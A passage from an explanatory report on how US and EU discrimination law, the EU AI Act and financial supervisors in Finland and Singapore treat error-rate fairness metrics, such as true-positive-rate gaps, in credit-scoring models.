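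These suits matter because an agency can change its regulation and enforcement but not the statute. Black and colleagues note that the rule does not resolve whether ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

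| Law | Federal agencies | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, disparate impact | CFPB: the statute does not cover it. FTC: no enforcement | Lower courts have allowed claims. The Supreme Court has not ruled |
| FHA, disparate impact | Low priority under the 2025 executive order | The Supreme Court allowed claims in 2015 |
| Both statutes, disparate treatment | Still unlawful | Long recognized |

Private plaintiffs can still sue under either statute. For a mortgage, they can rely on the Supreme Court's decision about the FHA. For a car loan or credit card, they would have to persuade a court to follow the earlier decisions on ECOA despite the new regulation. They would also need data on race, which lenders generally can't collect for such loans except as voluntary answers in their own compliance tests, and few lenders do so.

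The loss of federal supervision may change lenders' behavior more than the legal uncertainty. Participants told Black and colleagues that they tested their models mainly because examiners visited regularly, not because they feared lawsuits. Even before the new rule, the CFPB had announced that it would stop conducting bias examinations based solely on statistical evidence. A TPR gap is statistical evidence, so a lender with one now has little reason to expect the CFPB to ask about it.

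Caro and colleagues think differential validity might survive this change better than approval-rate measures, because people who object to balancing outcomes between groups may still support more accurate predictions. The argument may help persuade those people, but a plaintiff can't use an accuracy gap to make a disparate-impact claim under ECOA unless a court accepts such claims.

States can still apply their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination. California legislators have also considered the Automated Decisions Safety Act (A.B. 1018), a broader bill on automated decisions. Black and colleagues cite it among recent proposals to combat algorithmic discrimination.

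New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. A lender can answer part of that argument by changing the cutoff it applies to all applicants or finding better data, neither of which requires treating applicants differently by race. If those changes don't close the gap between racial groups, the lender can still defend its policy as a business necessity, provided that New Jersey's rule allows the same defense as the federal test.

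## Error-rate measures in European law and supervisory guidance

European Union (EU) law bans discrimination in access to services, including credit, but sets no limit on how far approval rates or error rates may differ between groups. Someone who challenges a lender's TPR gap has to show that it amounts to direct or indirect discrimination.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that a lender can justify it only under a few exemptions written into the law, and that it is unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. Using a criterion that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, counts as using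 the characteristic itself. The link has to be very close. The Court of Justice did not regard country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin in a case where a credit institution required an extra identity check for a customer born outside the EU.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can justify such a rule under the proportionality test by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Suppose a bank refuses all part-time workers, most of whom are women. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate only if part-time workers default more often, and necessary only if no method that excludes fewer women, such as checking each applicant's income and debts, would predict default as well.

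The EU's directives on goods and services prohibit discrimination only by racial or ethnic origin and sex. EU directives prohibit discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in employment but not in lending, and they don't cover income or social background. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the gap in error rates between applicants under 25 and older applicants, but even a wide gap of this kind would not breach the directives. Member states can go further, and Finland's law also covers age and language. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more characteristics but applies only in areas that EU law governs.

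The courts have no fixed threshold for a "particular disadvantage". In one employment case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the Court of Justice did not consider the women's figure considerably smaller. Model 1's TPRs of 80% and 70% are only slightly further apart. A court that followed that case might find the gap too small to need justifying, although judges also weigh the context.

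Unequal error rates can still serve as evidence of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch student who complained that exam software often failed to recognize their face, apparently because of their dark skin. In a 2022 interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the student's experience and research on face recognition were enough to presume indirect discrimination. The university then had to prove it had not broken the law. A refused borrower could use a TPR gap in the same way, but only the lender is likely to have the figures. If the lender withholds them, a court can take that into account when deciding whether to shift the burden of proof.

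Using separate cutoffs for each group to close a gap could itself be direct discrimination, just as it could be disparate treatment in the United States. The risk is especially clear in the United Kingdom. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) write in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that direct discrimination there generally has no defense, "however benign the motives". They found no UK legal guidance on using protected characteristics in automated decisions. British law makes an exception for financial services, which may use age when they price risk.

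### The bias-preserving argument

Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in the fact that a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, see this as a problem. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor, which reproduces every recorded outcome, is guaranteed to satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. They classify 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equal opportunity, equalized odds, calibration and predictive parity.

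All four combined measures also equal zero for a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor violates demographic parity if repayment rates differ between groups, because it reproduces that difference. Equalized odds permits the difference, even if it results from past discrimination.

Wachter and colleagues draw a legal conclusion from this:

1. EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing inequality between groups as well as treating people alike.
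2. A model that satisfies a bias-preserving measure tends to reproduce whatever inequality its training data contain.
3. Where such inequality is known to exist, a claimant can point to it as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, so the company has to justify the model.
4. The justification may fail, because a bias-transforming measure could be a less discriminatory way to achieve the same aim.

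The third step is too strong. A lender's decisions affect borrowers, not the measure used to test them. If one lender arrives at Model 1 using equalized odds and another arrives at the same model without any fairness test, the effects on Group B are the same. A claimant would still have to show that the decisions disadvantage the group.

A pensions case discussed by Weerts and colleagues also gives some support for treating inherited inequality more leniently. A cut affected more men than women because men had received the larger pensions. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, argued that the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen existing economic inequality between the sexes. The comparison may not help a lender who argues that its decisions also merely reflect existing differences. The pension cut fell mainly on the group that was already better off,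 while refusing more loans to a poorer group could deepen its disadvantage.

Wachter and colleagues accept error-rate measures for diagnosing problems, but object mainly to using them as the standard for decisions in areas with a history of inequality. They also warn that enforcing demographic parity in lending regardless of ability to repay could bankrupt more people in a disadvantaged group.

### Comparing applicants with similar incomes

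They prefer conditional demographic disparity, a measure they proposed in earlier work. It compares approvals and refusals among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. Within each income band, an analyst subtracts Group B's share of all approvals from its share of all refusals. A positive result means that the group receives more than its share of the refusals. The analyst can average the results across bands to get a single figure, weighting each band by its number of applicants.

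Suppose 800 of Group A's 1,000 applicants and 500 of Group B's have higher incomes. In both groups, Model 1 approves 85% of higher-income applicants and 35% of lower-income ones. This produces the same totals as before.

| Applicants compared | Approved: A, B | Refused: A, B | Group B's share of approvals | Group B's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 750, 600 | 250, 400 | 44% | 62% |
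| Higher income | 680, 425 | 120, 75 | 38% | 38% |
| Lower income | 70, 175 | 130, 325 | 71% | 71% |
| Would repay | 720, 560 | 180, 240 | 44% | 57% |
| Would default | 30, 40 | 70, 160 | 57% | 70% |

Among all applicants, the disparity in approval rates is about 17 points. Income accounts for all of it, so it disappears among people in the same income band. The last two rows condition on repayment instead, and the disparity there is about 13 points. Equalized odds requires the disparity to be zero in both rows, so equalized odds is a form of conditional demographic parity in which the condition is the outcome.

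The same decisions therefore produce a disparity of 17, 0 or 13 points, depending on the condition. A lender that wanted Model 1 to look fair would condition on income. Wachter and colleagues recognize that developers may pick a favorable condition, but think that publishing the choice would let regulators and borrowers challenge it.

The objection they make to equalized odds also applies to comparing applicants with equal incomes. If women earn less because of discrimination, comparing women and men with equal incomes hides the effect of that discrimination on their access to credit. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example from employment, where basing new employees' pay on their previous salaries could be indirect discrimination because it tends to perpetuate the gender pay gap. A measure described as "bias transforming" may therefore still use an unfair condition.

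Averaging across bands is also a problem because disparities in opposite directions can cancel. When the condition is repayment, Model 2's disparity is 13 points among repayers and −10 points among defaulters, and the weighted average is 10 points. Publishing the figure for each band avoids this.

Conditional demographic disparity is also meant to inform a judge, who decides whether the condition is appropriate and the disparity acceptable. Training a model to meet a parity constraint is a different task, and the results may vary between uses. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) found that the same method for reducing bias performed differently in each of three experimental scenarios.

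### Is repayment a biased record?

The bias-preserving argument is most persuasive when the recorded outcome is somebody's past decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a hiring model trained on a company's past hiring decisions, which reflect its managers' prejudices. A lender that trained a model on past approvals would have the same problem. Repayment is different because it is something the borrower does, not a loan officer's opinion.

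Courts are also likely to accept that lenders may legitimately predict repayment. Sargeant and Magnusson cite an English county court ruling that lenders have a legitimate aim in protecting loan repayment and that the mortgage market could not survive otherwise.

Lenders nevertheless influence whether borrowers repay. On a three-year loan of €10,000, the monthly payment is about €313 at 8% interest and €372 at 20%. If lenders charge one group 20% because they expect more defaults, some of its members will miss payments they could have afforded at 8%. The records will then appear to confirm the lenders' expectation. Lower wages and smaller savings can have the same effect.

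Repayment records are less vulnerable to individual prejudice than hiring records, but they can still reflect the effects of discrimination. Whether a lender should treat someone differently because of a default caused by hardship is a question about what people deserve, and philosophers disagree about it too.

Sargeant and Magnusson suggest a different test, based on whether the lender has estimated risk correctly. In their view, the law may allow a lender to act on a true difference in risk between groups, but a lender can be liable if its estimates are wrong in a way that disadvantages one of them. Let ε be an applicant's predicted chance of repaying minus the true chance, G the applicant's group, and L the legitimate information about the applicant, such as income and debts. Conditional estimation parity requires that

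E[ε | G, L] = E[ε | L].

Applicants with the same legitimate characteristics should have the same average estimation error in every group. Suppose people with a certain income and level of debt have an 80% chance of repaying in both groups, but the model estimates 80% for those in Group A and 70% for those in Group B. The average errors are 0 and −10 percentage points, so the model fails the test. If the true chance in Group B is instead 70%, the model passes, even though the lender may refuse a larger share of the Group B applicants who would repay.

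A TPR gap combines a lender's mistakes with differences in risk, and this test separates them. But nobody can observe an applicant's true chance of repaying, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge, so an auditor has to estimate it. Individual errors can also cancel out in the average. Among the people in Group D who scored 0.60, the error was −0.30 for half and +0.30 for the other half, and only an auditor with their rent records could see those errors.

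### A Finnish borrower refused by statistics

A Finnish tribunal applied discrimination law to a credit score in a decision dated March 21, 2018. The case concerned the information used to calculate the score, and the tribunal did not need to compare error rates.

The facts come from AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. In July 2015, a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company, Svea Ekonomi, had no record of him missing a payment and did not ask about his income. It relied on a score from an outside provider, which awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company refused the applicant, a Finnish-speaking man from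 a rural area, but would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled that the practice was direct discrimination on several grounds at once, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. It ordered Svea Ekonomi to stop or pay a €100,000 fine. The Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply. The company objected that no outside body should set its lending criteria, but it did not appeal.

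The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. As Sargeant and Magnusson report, it rejected the method because an assessment of creditworthiness should concern the applicant's own credit history, income and assets. The company could not base its decision solely on the behavior of other people who resembled him. The tribunal then considered each characteristic:

| Characteristic | The tribunal's view |
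|---|---|
| Sex | The lender could not use it, because EU law prohibits it as a risk factor in financial services |
| First language | Using it in effect separated people along ethnic lines, without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | The lender had not shown that data about an area reveal whether an individual resident can repay |
| Age | The lender could not justify using it here, though it might be relevant when assessing young people |

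Equal error rates would not have answered these objections. The lottery that satisfies equalized odds reduces both error gaps to zero, but the lender still bases its decisions on group membership. It refuses some applicants in Group A who score 0.96 and approves everyone with that score in Group B. Someone in Group A who loses the lottery could say, like the Finnish applicant, that the lender would have approved them if they had belonged to the other group.

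Conversely, a lender that looked only at each applicant's income, debts and payment history could answer the tribunal's objection and still have a gap in true positive rates between groups. That gap might be evidence of indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

The tribunal did not prohibit credit scoring. AlgorithmWatch explains that a company may still calculate a statistical score for someone without a credit history, but may not base its decision on that score alone. Taken literally, the objection to using other people's behavior would rule out all credit scoring, since every score draws on other borrowers' records. The ruling comes from one national tribunal and does not bind courts in other countries.

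### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must examine the system's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

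A lender may find it hard to supply representative data, because its repayment records leave out everyone it refused. The Act deals more directly with missing information about groups by letting providers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, if they need it to detect and correct bias. Lenders that use a high-risk system must also arrange human oversight and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

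The Act does not name a fairness metric or set an acceptable gap. It requires providers to record in their technical documentation which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, so a regulator can see which ones they chose. But for Model 2, one provider could report the signed average index of zero and another the TPR gap of 10 points.

Providers can rely on European technical standards to show that they comply with the Act. A standard could therefore make one metric common practice, but meeting the standard would not protect a lender from a claim under discrimination law.

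A 2026 amendment postponed lenders' and providers' duties under the AI Act for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Discrimination law applies in the meantime.

### How supervisors approach the choice

Eight years after the tribunal's decision, *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported that some lenders had still not checked whether their scoring criteria were lawful under equality legislation. The finding came from a review of how lenders assess creditworthiness. In a separate assessment, FIN-FSA found that some consumer lenders used sex or native language to assess credit risk. Both findings concern the inputs to a score, which a supervisor can check by reading a list of variables. Checking error rates requires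 data on repayment and group membership.

In February 2026, Estonia's equality commissioner (Soolise võrdõiguslikkuse ja võrdse kohtlemise volinik) published an opinion on whether lenders may use sex to assess credit risk. The opinion, *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel*, was a response to a request.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has gone further towards a procedure for choosing a metric. It first issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), which require firms to avoid disadvantaging people systematically without justification. Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* points out that the principles do not specify which fairness measure, if any, would reveal such disadvantage. As a member of Veritas, a group of more than 25 banks, insurers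 and AI firms that MAS convened, the institute then helped write a method for applying the principles.

MAS chose credit scoring as one of the first two uses to study. The bank UOB and the company Element AI took charge of developing metrics for it, according to KrASIA's *Singapore’s MAS is developing fairness metrics for responsible AI adoptions*. The resulting assessment has five parts, which Li (2021) sets out in a presentation:

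1. Describe the system's objectives and context.
2. Examine the data and models for unintended bias.
3. Measure disadvantage.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes.
5. Examine how the firm monitors the system.

Choosing measures and metrics is a separate step in the assessment, alongside defining its scope and gathering information. The firm therefore has to justify a metric by what its system is for and whom it could harm. A lender worried about turning away creditworthy people could justify using the TPR gap on this basis. If it also worried about leaving borrowers with debts they can't repay, it would have a reason to report the FPR gap too.

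This procedure makes the reasons for a choice easier to inspect, but two lenders could follow it and choose different metrics for the same model. In 2022 the consortium released a toolkit that automates the assessment of fairness metrics (Mondo Visione, 2022). A bank that uses it doesn't need to write its own formulas, but still has to decide which errors matter and how large a gap it can defend.
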